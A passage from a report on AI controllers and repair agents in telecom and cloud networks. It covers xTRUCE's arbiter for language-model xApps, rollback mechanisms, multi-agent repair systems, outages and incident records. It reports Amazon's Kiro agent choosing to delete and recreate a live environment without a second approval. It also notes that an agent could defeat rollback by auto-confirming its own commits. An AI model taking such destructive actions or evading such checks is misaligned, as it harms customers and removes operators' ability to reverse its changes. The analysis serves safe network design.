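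$$V_\ell = \sum_i \beta_i\, \xi_i^2$$

where $\xi_i$ is the amount by which the action misses target $i$, and $\beta_i$ is the target's weight. Squaring the shortfalls tends to spread them out. If two equally weighted targets have to miss by 2 Mbit/s in total, missing each by 1 costs 2, while missing one by the full 2 costs 4. The arbiter minimises the highest-priority class first, then holds that result fixed while it works on the next.

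Several actions may do equally well in Stage I. Stage II chooses among them by minimising the shortfalls on soft targets plus a penalty for changing the previous action. Stage II can give up a tiny amount on the hard targets, within a tolerance the operator sets.

The arbiter then sends each xApp a conflict certificate, a data record of how far the action missed that xApp's hard targets and which limits prevented it from meeting them. For each limit, the certificate also estimates how much the result would improve if the operator relaxed it slightly. The xApp can use this to propose a more realistic target. The operator receives the full certificate and can change its own rules or priorities.

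If the calculation runs late, the arbiter uses a stored action. In periods that include slower decisions, such as whether to switch a cell off, it uses the best checked result so far. In other periods, it repeats the previous action if that still satisfies the limits. If not, it uses a simple baseline that keeps the same cells on and satisfies the limits with as little transmit power as possible. This works like the refinery design that switches to a verified controller, except that the trigger here is a missed deadline.

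### An invented example with two xApps

The numbers in this example are invented. A cell is transmitting at 6 watts and cannot exceed 10. A protected user receives 0.5 Mbit/s for each watt. The operator guarantees that user 2.5 Mbit/s, which takes 5 watts, and allows the power to change by at most 2 watts per period. The arbiter can therefore choose any power from 5 to 8 watts.

The coverage xApp sets a hard target of 3.5 Mbit/s for the user, which takes 7 watts. The energy xApp sets a soft target of no more than 3 watts. Stage I finds that any power from 7 to 8 watts meets the hard target. Stage II picks 7 watts because it is closest to the energy target and requires the smallest change.

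Suppose the coverage xApp makes an error and requests 6 Mbit/s, which would take 12 watts. The arbiter raises the power to 8 watts, the most it can reach in one period. The certificate reports a shortfall of 2 Mbit/s and identifies the limit on power changes as the obstacle. In the next period the power reaches 10 watts, the shortfall shrinks to 1 Mbit/s, and the obstacle is now the cell's maximum power. If the xApp lowers its target to 5 Mbit/s, the cell can meet it.

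The faulty request never broke a limit, but it pushed the cell to full power and completely overrode the energy target. xTRUCE can therefore prevent prohibited actions but not wasteful ones. An operator could reduce the waste by also limiting how large a target each xApp may request.

### Simulations with faulty proposals and language models

Xia and colleagues simulated four cells with 20 users, three of them guaranteed 2 Mbit/s. To imitate a language model that hallucinates, they corrupted the xApps' proposals at levels ranging from none to complete. xTRUCE broke no physical limit or guarantee at any level.

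One comparison method turned the xApps' most demanding targets directly into commands, which broke a physical limit in 99% of periods even when the proposals were uncorrupted. Another reduced the commands to fit the physical limits but left at least one protected user below the guaranteed rate in 65% to 92% of periods.

Neither comparison method enforced the operator's guarantees, so the test mainly shows the value of enforcing them. A simple method that enforced the same limits might also have had no violations. Xia and colleagues also tested their arbiter with every target at the same priority. Protected users then missed their 3 Mbit/s target by up to about 0.1 Mbit/s, and by almost nothing with the full method. The priority order therefore added little protection beyond the fixed limits in that test.

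They then used live language models for two xApps. ChatGPT-5.6 set targets for data rates, and Claude Sonnet 5 set caps on energy use. Each began with an impossible target and had 16 rounds to revise it. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, started with a cap of 50 watts, which an active cell's circuits use even when the cell transmits nothing. The table gives the average share of rounds in which the network missed the target.

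| Feedback to the language model | ChatGPT-5.6, data rate | Claude Sonnet 5, energy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict certificate | 24% | 29% |
| Only whether it met the target | 79% | 82% |
| None | 99% | 96% |

All the modes used the same arbiter, so the differences came from the feedback. With certificates, ChatGPT typically reached a feasible target after one round and Claude within three. Claude then briefly missed again because it set its cap at exactly the previous round's consumption, which left no room for normal variation.

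These percentages measure how well the models learned to make feasible requests. They do not show that service improved, because a model can meet its target by requesting less. To judge the benefit for users, an operator would also need to know what data rates users received after each negotiation.

### Tests over the air

The radio test was smaller and used one indoor cell and four 5G devices, one of them protected. Scripted xApps replaced the language models so that Xia and colleagues could repeat the same faulty proposals. The arbiter controlled only the devices' shares of spectrum, because the test equipment did not accept power commands.

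xTRUCE issued an action that satisfied the limits in every 100-millisecond period. The calculation usually took about 13 milliseconds, but it ran late in 58 of 540 periods, or 10.7%. In another 33 it finished on time without a new action that passed the checks. The arbiter therefore relied on its fallbacks in about 17% of periods, and they worked each time. That is a useful test of the fallbacks, but 540 periods amount to only 54 seconds of operation.

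Larger networks would depend more on the fallbacks. In simulations with 1-second periods, the arbiter finished a new action in every period with one cell and five users, but in only 71% of periods with six cells and 30 users. A RIC may control many more than six cells. The actions would still satisfy the limits, but they would respond less well to current demand. An operator could divide the network among several arbiters, though each would have to allow for interference from cells it did not control.

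### What "provably safe" means

Xia and colleagues call xTRUCE "provably safe" because the arbiter sends only actions that it has checked against the limits, or a baseline action that they assume is also within the limits. Proposals affect only the choice among permitted actions, so a faulty one can't change this. This design has an advantage over trying to make each xApp reliable, particularly when the xApps are language models.

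But the proof assumes that a permitted action always exists. In the invented example, suppose the protected user walks behind a thick wall and receives only 0.2 Mbit/s per watt. The guaranteed 2.5 Mbit/s would take 12.5 watts, but the cell can supply only 10. No action meets both the guarantee and the power limit, so the arbiter has no safe action to store. In the simulations, Xia and colleagues kept only network conditions in which the guaranteed rates were reachable. An operator can't choose its network conditions, so it needs a further rule for which guarantee to give up first.

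The arbiter also needs correct measurements. If its estimate is that the user receives 0.5 Mbit/s per watt when the true figure is 0.4, it may approve 5 watts and deliver 2 Mbit/s instead of 2.5. In the radio test, Xia and colleagues measured the data rate of one resource block once, in advance, and the arbiter used that figure throughout. This was reasonable in a room with a strong signal, but for a person walking down a street, the figure could be wrong within seconds. They reported whether each allocation satisfied the limits, which is weaker evidence than measuring whether the protected device received its guaranteed rate.

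Interference causes a similar problem because the arbiter uses the previous period's value. The simulations included a margin for the largest increase in interference that the limits on power changes would allow. This margin protects users only if the neighbouring cells stay within the same limits, and a cell that belongs to another arbiter might increase its power faster.

One of the paper's two theorems proves that the arbiter respects the order of priorities. The other proves that, under certain conditions, the prices in the certificate are exact for the modelled network. Neither proves that the operator wrote the right rules. If the rules don't include a minimum capacity for emergency calls, the arbiter may approve an action that leaves none for them. "Safe within the modelled limits" would be a more accurate description.

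All the xApps also depend on the same arbiter, so a wrong limit or measurement could lead it to approve harmful actions in every cell it controls. An independent monitor of dropped calls and data rates would help detect this, provided it does not use the arbiter's estimates.

### Trials in operators' networks

The public evidence on arbiters comes from simulations and laboratory cells, while operators' announced trials in live networks mostly involve the slower rApps. RCR Wireless News' *AT&T deploys third-party rApp on live network using Ericsson AI platform* (2025) reports that, after "rigorous testing", AT&T put an outside company's rApp into its live network, where it pursues goals that AT&T sets through policies. AT&T has also worked with an rApp written by generative AI, but TelecomTV's *AT&T, Aira Technologies and Ericsson mark an rApp world first* says that rApp ran in an Ericsson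 laboratory configured to resemble AT&T's network.

Verizon plans to use Ericsson's controller for rApps nationwide. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Verizon and Ericsson Advance AI-Native RAN Operations with Nationwide EIC Rollout*, the companies demonstrated rApps for cell shaping and traffic steering in a live network. These two functions could conflict indirectly, since both can affect which cell serves a phone. The companies say cell shaping increased download throughput by up to 8.9%, but this is the best result, and an operator would also need to know how much service deteriorated in the worst-affected cell.

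In early 2026, Ericsson and KDDI tested an interference-reducing rApp on a large group of live 4G and 5G cells in Japan. In an announcement carried by Pipeline, the companies said that uplink performance improved even though uplink traffic was 10% higher.

Rakuten Mobile's system, also in Japan, is closest to the energy-saving example. Rakuten Symphony, which sells the technology, says that rApps forecast each cell's traffic, idle equipment when demand is low and restore it as demand returns. People set the goals and limits but do not approve each decision. Automatic restoration is an important safeguard, but its value depends on its speed. An earthquake at 3 a.m. could cause a surge of calls when the most capacity is idle. Rakuten could test the safeguard by simulating a surge at night and measuring how many calls fail before the equipment is back on.

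As operators add more rApps, these can also conflict, which xTRUCE does not handle. Li and colleagues' system addresses these conflicts with one language model that chooses xApps for the operator's goals and another that diagnoses failures. After each deployment, ordinary software checks whether the network is meeting every goal. If all permitted attempts fail, the existing services return to their previous policies.

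Li and colleagues tested the system on 10 combinations of goals, with five runs of each, and also demonstrated it on a live radio testbed. With one of the language models, adding the diagnosis step increased the number of cases that met every goal by 50%. But the system detects some conflicts only by trying a policy on the network. The simulation measured each attempt for two minutes, so users of a live network could have poor service for at least that long each time an attempt failed. xTRUCE avoids some of this harm by checking actions before sending them, but Li and colleagues' system can detect problems that the limits don't cover.

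## AI agents that repair networks and reverse their own changes

An arbiter can check an xApp's command in advance because the command changes a few values with known limits. Repairs by an AI agent are harder to check. An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a series of actions and carries them out through software tools. It may restart a router or edit a route filter without being certain what caused the fault. If the repair makes things worse, a person or a program must reverse it quickly.

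### From snapshot to confirmation

Suppose an agent proposes changing a handover setting on 1,000 base stations to reduce dropped calls. The software that applies the change first saves a snapshot of the existing settings, then changes only 10 stations. A health check compares their dropped calls, failed registrations and alarms with those of similar stations that kept the old setting, because a storm or a football match would affect both groups. After an observation period, the software either keeps the change and extends it to more stations, or restores the snapshot.

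The observation period has to be long enough for damage to show. If the 10 stations carry 10,000 calls an hour and normally drop 0.5% of them, about 50 calls drop in an hour, typically varying by about 7 either way by chance. A change that raises the rate to 0.7% adds 20 dropped calls an hour, well above that variation. In the first ten minutes, it adds only about 3 to the usual 8, which could easily be chance. The period must be longer still to catch a fault that appears only at the evening peak.

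Starting with a few devices does not always limit the blast radius. At Rogers, three distribution routers were enough to flood every core router.

### A change that cuts off the engineer

Network equipment has had a simple form of automatic reversal for years. *RFC 6241* (Enns, 2011) defines NETCONF, a protocol for configuring routers and other equipment. An engineer prepares changes in a candidate configuration, which has no effect on traffic, and then commits them to the running configuration. In a confirmed commit, the device applies the changes at once but restores the old configuration unless it receives a second, confirming commit within a time limit, which is 600 seconds by default. Nokia routers use the same default.

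Suppose an engineer tightens a router's access rules at 2:00 a.m. and accidentally blocks her own connection. She can no longer send any commands, including the confirming commit. Under the standard, the router must restore the old configuration as soon as her session ends, but a blocked connection can look idle, so the router may not detect the loss. In that case, the timer runs out at 2:10, the router restores the old rules, and she can log in again. Juniper's *Commit the Candidate Configuration Only After Confirmation Using NETCONF* describes the same use of rollback to restore access after a change has blocked it.

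The engineer can also attach a token to the commit so that the trial continues if her session is lost. She then uses the token to confirm the commit from a new session. This tests the access rules better, because an old connection may survive rules that block every new one. But losing the session no longer triggers an immediate reversal. A verified correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* also lets the device continue such a trial after a reboot, instead of having to restore the old configuration.

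Automatic reversal can remove other people's changes. If a colleague changes the same router at 2:04, a reversal at 2:10 may delete that change too. Enns therefore strongly recommends locking a shared configuration during the trial. Locks matter even more if several AI agents are repairing faults at once.

If Rogers had used a confirmed commit to delete its route filter at 4:43 a.m., and nobody had confirmed the change, the distribution routers would have restored the filter by 4:53 without anyone having to reach them. The core gateways had begun to fail by 4:45, so the automatic rollback would not have prevented the outage. But it would have stopped the flood of routes at its source and might have saved much of the 14 hours engineers spent looking for the cause.

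An AI agent can easily defeat this protection by sending the confirming commit a minute after every change. The timer then never expires, and bad changes become permanent. A separate program should send the confirmation, and only after test calls or test traffic have passed through the changed equipment.

### What a restored configuration leaves broken

A running network builds up state, such as which phones have registered, which sessions are open and which requests are waiting. Restoring the old configuration does not repair that state after a fault, which is why most of AT&T's 12-hour recovery came after it had reversed its faulty change.

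Queues show the problem most simply. Suppose a server receives 900 requests a second, can process 1,000, and stops for ten minutes. If every request waits, 540,000 have accumulated by the time the old configuration is back. The server can clear only 100 more a second than arrive, so it needs another 90 minutes to catch up. More generally, the time to clear the queue is

$$t_{\text{clear}} = \frac{aT}{c-a}$$

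where $a$ is the arrival rate, $c$ the server's capacity and $T$ the length of the stoppage. A network that normally runs close to its capacity recovers slowly even from a short fault. If waiting requests expire and start again, it may not recover at all until engineers reduce the load.

An agent cannot reverse everything it does. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents recover from interrupted tasks, sorts tasks into reversible, compensatable and irreversible. It classes a cross-border payment as compensatable, since a second payment can return the money, and an urgent page to an engineer as irreversible. In a mobile network, an agent can reverse a change of transmit power and compensate for disconnecting phones by helping them register again, but it cannot reverse or compensate for a failed emergency call.

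In all 12 of the benchmark's held-out tasks, the connection fails after the agent's change has taken effect but before the agent receives an acknowledgement, so the agent doesn't know whether to repeat the command. Repeating "raise the power by 2 watts" would raise it by 4 watts in total, whereas "set the power to 6 watts" can be repeated safely. A repair agent should therefore send target values rather than increments, and read the current value before it tries again.

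### Repair agents in Microsoft's cloud network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of repair agents in live use. The system it describes runs in the cloud network of "a major cloud provider", evidently Microsoft, where Malik works in Azure Networking. It uses four agents. An intake agent classifies each incident and decides whether the system is allowed to handle it. A planning agent picks the most likely cause and writes a plan, with criteria for success and for aborting. An execution agent locks the device, records its condition and carries out the plan one step at a time. A verification agent checks the result and watches for a relapse during an observation period. If the check fails or the device's health deteriorates too far, the system starts reversing its changes without waiting for a person.

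The agents' permissions depend on whether an action is read-only, low-risk, high-risk or destructive. The system also restricts each agent to certain devices or data centres, and limits how often agents may act and how many devices they may affect at once.

Before each repair, the system uses the network's layout to estimate the blast radius, or how much of the network the repair could disrupt. If two routers share traffic and each runs at 45% of its capacity, taking one out for repair would load the other to 90%, which is acceptable. If each ran at 60%, the second router would need 120% of its capacity, so the system should block the repair and call a person. The system also checks whether other work in progress, such as another agent restarting the second router, could add to the disruption.

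This estimate is only as accurate as the model of the network behind it. Counting the customers connected to Rogers' three distribution routers would have missed the danger, because the damage spread through the routing protocol. Malik reports that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius. That is encouraging for the types of repair the system performs, but it is weak evidence about repairs whose effects can spread in this way.

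Language models can give different answers to the same question, so fixed software checks every plan before the execution agent runs it. For critical decisions, several runs of a model must also agree. The second safeguard is weaker because runs of one model may share the same mistake, as identical copies of a trip model would in a refinery.

The system has five levels of autonomy.

| Level | What the agent may do |
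|---|---|
| 0, advisory | Suggests an action, which a person carries out |
| 1, supervised | Acts after a person approves |
| 2, monitored | Acts alone, and a person reviews the action afterwards |
| 3, autonomous | Acts without people on approved categories of fault |
| 4, self-improving | Also revises its own procedures |

To move up a level, an agent must perform well for a minimum period on five measures: success rate, speed, unnecessary or incorrect actions, rollbacks and human overrides. Past success can be misleading. Rogers' algorithm lowered the risk rating of the change that caused the outage because earlier changes had succeeded. Malik's design reduces this danger by approving autonomous work only for particular categories of fault, so an agent that has reset thousands of links does not gain permission to edit core routes. Level 4 is the hardest to justify because the agent can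 rewrite its own procedures, which makes its earlier record a less reliable guide to how it will behave.

The system demotes an agent for a category if too many repairs in that category fail. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can return to advisory mode. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds, but suppose an agent makes 20 repairs a week in one category and loses its autonomy after three failures in a week. If its true failure rate is an acceptable 5%, it will be demoted by chance about once every 13 weeks. If the rate rises to 20%, it has about a 79% chance of being demoted in the first week. But at least three repairs have to fail first, which would be intolerable if one failure could disconnect a city. Demotion therefore suits small, frequent faults, while rare, large ones need the blast-radius limit.

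### Above 90%, but of how many incidents?

Malik reports that for well-understood types of failure, the system resolves more than 90% of incidents without human help, in minutes instead of hours. It makes unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, and none has visibly harmed customers. The system automatically rolled back a small percentage of its repair attempts, all within the time allowed.

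The 90% figure applies only to well-understood failures. If those make up 40% of all incidents, the agents resolve about 36% of the total. That would still save engineers a lot of work, but it would leave them with the harder cases and fewer easy ones to learn from.

Malik is the paper's only author. Its text gives no incident counts, and this omission matters most for the claim about harm. If the agents made 100 unnecessary repairs and none hurt a customer, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 10,000 such repairs, it would be at most about 0.03%. A large cloud network could easily produce 10,000 unnecessary repairs, but readers cannot tell which count is closer to the actual one. The paper also doesn't compare the system with a conventional one that has the same limits and rollback but no language model.

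Much of this design should work in a telecom network. Snapshots, device locks, risk-based permissions and an independent check after each repair don't depend on what traffic the routers carry. An operator's core and transport networks also often have spare routes, as cloud networks do.

Another router can usually take over from one under repair, but in a radio network, a rural base station may be the only one for miles. The check for spare capacity would then block many repairs unless the operator accepted a short local outage. A mobile operator also cannot control how millions of phones retry, switch networks or lose their registration, whereas a cloud company controls the servers at both ends of most of its internal connections. Agents cannot fix a cut cable or an empty generator by reconfiguring the network.

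### A rule for undoing failed repairs

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an exact rule for automatic reversal and measures how much it helps. The system repairs cloud software with separate agents for detection, diagnosis, mitigation and undo. Only the mitigation and undo agents can change anything, and they can never do so at the same time. A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next.

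The rule treats each attempted repair as a transaction, a group of up to 20 commands that the system keeps or undoes as a whole. It first records the state of the software and calculates how severe the fault is:

$$\mu = w_1 A + w_2 V + w_3 L$$

Here $A$ is the number of alerts, $V$ the number of broken service commitments and $L$ the number of unhealthy machines. The weights $w$ set how much each counts. After the last command, the system calculates the severity again and keeps the repair if the severity is no higher than before. If the severity has risen or the whole system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

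In one of the paper's examples, an agent moves work off a faulty machine. The severity rises from 12 to 18 partway through, then falls to 9, so the system keeps the repair. In another, the agent installs a faulty software image, and the severity climbs from 15 to 30 before the undo agent brings it back to 15. The rule evaluates the group of commands as a whole because a good repair often makes things worse for a while, as in the first example. But customers are still affected by the temporary rise in both cases, so an operator would also want a limit on how severe the problem may get during an attempt.

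The rule lets an agent replace one fault with another of equal severity. With every weight set to 1, an agent could clear a minor alert, disable one machine and leave the total unchanged. If that machine handles emergency calls, the repair does serious harm. Fixed minimums for essential services, like the guarantees in xTRUCE, would prevent this.

Chen and colleagues prove that an attempt never leaves the severity above its original level, but the proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly. To make this assumption more realistic, STRATUS rejects commands that have no undo and makes some destructive ones recoverable. For example, when an agent tries to delete a file, STRATUS moves the file to backup storage instead. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that undo may still miss an application's own data and effects outside the system, and that their rules may not catch every destructive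 command.

*DART* (2026), which studies recovery in agents that use software tools, warns that saved checkpoints are necessary but not sufficient, because later work may depend on the step being undone. If an agent moves a cell to a new frequency and neighbouring cells then adjust, restoring only the first cell may cause interference.

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that inject faults into emulated cloud applications. One such fault is a wrong port number that stops one service from reaching another. The results below are for agents running on the language model GPT-4o.

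| Benchmark | Repair problems | Solved by STRATUS | Solved by the best other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 13 | 69% | 46% |
| ITBench | 18 | 50% | 9% |

The researchers also tested STRATUS with parts of the system removed. It solved 2 of the 13 AIOpsLab problems with a single attempt at each, 3 when it could retry but not undo its changes, and 9 when it could do both. Retrying helped little until STRATUS could undo the damage from a failed attempt and start again from the original fault. Thirteen problems are too few to measure the benefit precisely, but the increase from 3 to 9 is unlikely to be luck alone.

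The ITBench result is less convincing. In eight problems, STRATUS restarted failing components one by one, and the fault disappeared because the benchmark's fault injector did not recognise the restarted component. These restarts may account for most of the nine problems STRATUS solved. Chen and colleagues warn that restarting may not fix real faults that persist, such as misconfigurations and broken hardware. They also inspected the successful repairs on AIOpsLab and found that each had dealt with the cause of the failure or the condition that triggered it.

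STRATUS took 13.5 minutes on average to handle an AIOpsLab problem, about four times as long as the best other agent, and it retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems. On a live network, customers would wait through each failed attempt. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model would probably choose the right repair first more often. It would then have fewer mistakes to undo, so the rule could help less today.

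Evidence from live systems remains scarce. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, found that evidence for practices such as reversible agent actions comes mainly from code repositories and testbeds.

### Autonomy levels in telecom networks

Telecom operators often describe their automation with a scale from TM Forum, an industry association.

| Level | Name | Division of work |
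|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | People do the work with help from monitoring tools |
| 1 | Assisted operation | Software carries out repetitive tasks that people set up |
| 2 | Partial autonomy | Software runs closed loops for some equipment in certain conditions |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | Software adapts to changes within one part of the network |
| 4 | High autonomy | Software anticipates problems and makes decisions across several parts |
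| 5 | Full autonomy | Software runs every service and part of the network |

These numbers do not match Malik's. His level 3 lets an agent act on approved faults without people. An operator might place that anywhere from level 2 to level 4 on TM Forum's scale, depending on how much of the network the faults involve. An operator can also be at level 4 for saving energy in one city and at level 2 for its core routers. A company that claims a level should therefore specify the task and the part of the network.

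The scale describes how much work the software does, not how well the network recovers from the software's mistakes. A level 2 system that changes 10 base stations at a time and restores them automatically may be much safer than a level 4 system that changes a whole region at once.

In the telecom systems that companies have described publicly, live closed-loop control is mostly used for optimisation. Of the rApps already discussed, Rakuten Mobile's and one of AT&T's are in live use, while the results from Verizon and KDDI came from a demonstration and a trial. Telstra's 2026 project was a proof of concept.

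Repair is riskier than these optimisation tasks because the network is already in an unusual condition when the agent starts work. A demonstration can show that an agent finds and fixes a fault that engineers have prepared. It shows much less about how often the agent repairs equipment that was working, because measuring that takes months of operation in which most alarms are false or trivial. Malik's figure of less than 5% for unnecessary repairs is therefore useful, and telecom operators could publish the equivalent figure for their own agents. They could also report how many changes their agents made without approval, how many the agents reversed, and how often service stayed down after the reversal.

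### Redundant workers that undid each other's work

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in October 2025 in which automation deleted a working configuration and then could not repair it. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, which does not mention AI, attributes the outage to a hidden defect in the software that manages DNS records, which computers use to find each other's addresses. Several AI repair agents working on one network could interfere with each other in the same way.

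One program, the Planner, regularly wrote new plans for which addresses the DynamoDB database service should use. Three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, applied the plans. Each copy ran in a different group of data centres, so that losing one group would not stop the updates.

The plan numbers here are invented, but the order of events comes from AWS's account. The first Enactor picked up plan 100, checked that it was newer than the plan in use, and began to apply it, but unusual delays slowed it down. Meanwhile, the Planner kept writing new plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied plan 110 everywhere. The first Enactor then reached the main DynamoDB address and replaced plan 110 with plan 100, relying on its earlier check, which was now out of date. The second Enactor had started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied. It deleted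 plan 100, which was now live, leaving the main address with no entries.

The deletion also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying a new plan. Running three copies of the Enactor did not help, because all three needed the same records. Engineers had to repair the records by hand.

Each Enactor acted reasonably given what it had checked. The mistake was checking only once, at the start of a long job. An Enactor that compared plan numbers again at each write would probably have left plan 110 in place. Even after the overwrite, a clean-up that could not delete a live plan would have prevented the empty record. A simpler rule would be to reject any update that leaves a major service with no addresses.

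A lock, such as the one STRATUS uses to let only one agent make changes at a time, would also have stopped the overlap. But if the copy holding the lock stalls, as the first Enactor did, the others have to wait, and the network loses the benefit of having three copies. To limit the wait, the lock could expire after a few minutes, provided the stalled copy cannot write anything once it has lost the lock.

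### The outage after the repair

AWS restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, 2 hours and 37 minutes after the failure began. The whole disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours, so more than 80% of it came after the original fault was fixed.

During the first phase, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its leases, short-term records that show which servers are available for new work. It tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that leases expired before it could finish setting them up, which added more work to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse and says it had no established procedure for recovering from it. At 4:14 a.m. engineers began limiting new requests and restarting some of the machines to empty their queues, and by 5:28 all the leases were back.

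The next backlog formed in the system that gives new virtual servers their network settings. Some servers started work before their settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though the equipment was sound. Other automation then withdrew capacity, and returned it when the next check succeeded. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off part of this automatic response to keep healthy equipment in service.

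A repair agent that rolls back changes when health checks fail could make the same mistake. During a large recovery, many checks fail for temporary reasons, and reversing good changes would add to the load. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when checks fail. An agent's rollback needs a similar limit, and a rule that slows it down when failures appear everywhere at once.

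AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the defect and add protections. This sensible fallback was available only because people could still manage the records without the automation.

### An AI coding agent and a deleted environment

Two months later, in December 2025, AWS had a much smaller interruption that did involve an AI agent. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reported in 2026 that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, change a system that shows customers their spending. According to four people familiar with the matter, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that nobody else had to approve this change, although a second approval was normal.

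Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or through a manual change. It said the event affected only the Cost Explorer service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. GeekWire called the public rebuttal unusual. The Standard and The Decoder both relied on the Financial Times for their accounts of what Kiro did, so neither independently confirms it.

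The two accounts are mostly compatible, because an agent can choose a destructive action that an engineer's excessive permissions allow it to carry out. In its reply to the newspaper, Amazon did not deny that Kiro made the change, but said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that this engineer had broader permissions than expected. "User error" is a fair description of the permissions problem, but it does not explain why the agent judged deletion to be a good repair.

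Who gets the blame for the deletion hardly affects which safeguards are needed. Malik's scheme would class deleting an environment as a destructive action, which an operator could allow only people to take. STRATUS would have rejected the deletion or made it recoverable, if its rules recognised the command. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it also saw the missing second approval as part of the problem. However, a review requirement can be ignored, as happened at AT&T, where nobody carried out the review its rules required.

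The newspaper's claim of a second incident is harder to settle. Employees said an earlier disruption involved another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer. In its public reply, Amazon said the claim that a second event affected AWS was entirely false. But the newspaper quotes Amazon as saying that "in both instances" the cause was user error, and that the second did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. A second incident most likely did happen, but inside the company. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it published no error rates for people or tools, so outsiders cannot check this.

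A separate dispute concerned outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reported that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting about those incidents. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, the tool was working in advisory mode, and an engineer followed inaccurate advice that it had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Telecom operators could have the same problem if their repair agents read old procedures, so each procedure should carry a date and an owner, and the agent should not use one that nobody has checked since the equipment changed.

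## What incident records and reporting laws reveal about AI failures

The public learned from employees who spoke to a newspaper, not from an official record, that an AI tool had deleted part of a live AWS system. Refineries and telecom operators have to report their worst accidents and outages to the authorities. It is hard to tell from those records how often AI controllers fail, because the authorities designed them to describe harm, and they contain little information about what kind of controller was running.

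### What each record covers

In the EU, telecom operators report significant incidents to national regulators, which send summaries to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency. US operators report outages to the FCC. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) receives reports of serious chemical releases and investigates some of them. The European Commission runs eMARS, a database of major industrial accidents. The Artificial Intelligence Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository collect AI failures in every field, largely from news reports.

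| Record | What companies must report | Who can read it | Whether it identifies AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA's telecom reports | Incidents above national thresholds | Anyone can read the totals, without operators' names | No category for AI |
| FCC outage reports | Outages of at least 30 minutes and 900,000 user-minutes | The FCC keeps them confidential but publishes some investigations | Only if a published investigation mentions it |
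| CSB investigations | Releases that cause a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in damage | Anyone can read the investigations, which cover a minority of releases | Only if investigators write about it |
| eMARS | Accidents above set limits for deaths, injuries, damage or the amount released | Anyone can read summaries, without the site's name | Only if the summary mentions it |
| AIID and AIAAIC | Nothing | Anyone | Every entry concerns AI or another algorithm |

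A record of AI controller failures would need compulsory reporting and a label for AI, but none of the five records has both. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) concludes that the general AI databases miss incidents in critical infrastructure because participation is voluntary, few entries focus on one industry, and the databases classify incidents differently. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format to make classification consistent. This would make entries easier to compare, but it would not require refineries to report incidents.

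The thresholds also exclude failures that the safeguards caught. The FCC's threshold of 900,000 user-minutes equals 30,000 users without service for half an hour. Suppose an xApp disconnects a million phones and an automatic rollback restores them after 20 minutes. The loss is 20 million user-minutes, but the outage is too short to report. Better rollback therefore keeps failures out of the official record without making the controller any less likely to fail. Customers benefit, but we cannot tell from a fall in reported outages whether the AI has improved.

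### Searching the records for AI

The easiest record to check is ENISA's incident dashboard, CIRAS, because ENISA publishes the data behind it. The version of 18 June 2026 contains 10,024 incidents from telecoms, energy, health and other sectors. ENISA sorts them by cause, such as system failure, human error or third-party failure, and by the equipment involved, such as routers, base stations or industrial systems. Neither list includes AI or machine learning. The data consist of counts without descriptions, so a search for "xApp" or "reinforcement learning" would return nothing even if AI controllers had caused some of the incidents. The equipment labels for 7,387 incidents (74%) include "Other".

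Anyone can search the text of CSB's investigations and the eMARS summaries, but "AI" is a poor search term for refineries because it is also a standard abbreviation for an analogue input, the connection that brings a sensor's signal into a control system. A careful search would also use "neural network", "machine learning", "reinforcement learning" and the names of vendors' products. It would still miss a learned optimiser that investigators had described only as advanced process control.

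Finding no accidents involving AI would be weak evidence of safety in any case. Suppose a database describes 200 accidents, AI controllers ran 1% of the units during those years, and those units had accidents at the same rate as the others. On average, two of the accidents would involve AI, but there would be a 13% chance that none did. If investigators noticed and mentioned the AI only half the time, the chance of finding none would rise to 37%. Anyone who publishes such a search should give its terms, its date and the number of accidents it covered, along with an estimate of how many units were using AI.

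### European telecom outages in 2024

ENISA's figures are more useful for showing how conventional networks already fail. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) reports 188 incidents for 2024, up from 156 in 2023. It gives the damage in user hours, the number of affected users multiplied by the length of the incident.

| Root cause | Incidents in 2023 | Incidents in 2024 | Million user hours lost in 2023 | Million user hours lost in 2024 |
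|---|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | 96 | 113 | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 32 | 35 | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 12 | 25 | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 16 | 15 | 214 | 184 |
| All incidents | 156 | 188 | 3,906 | 1,743 |

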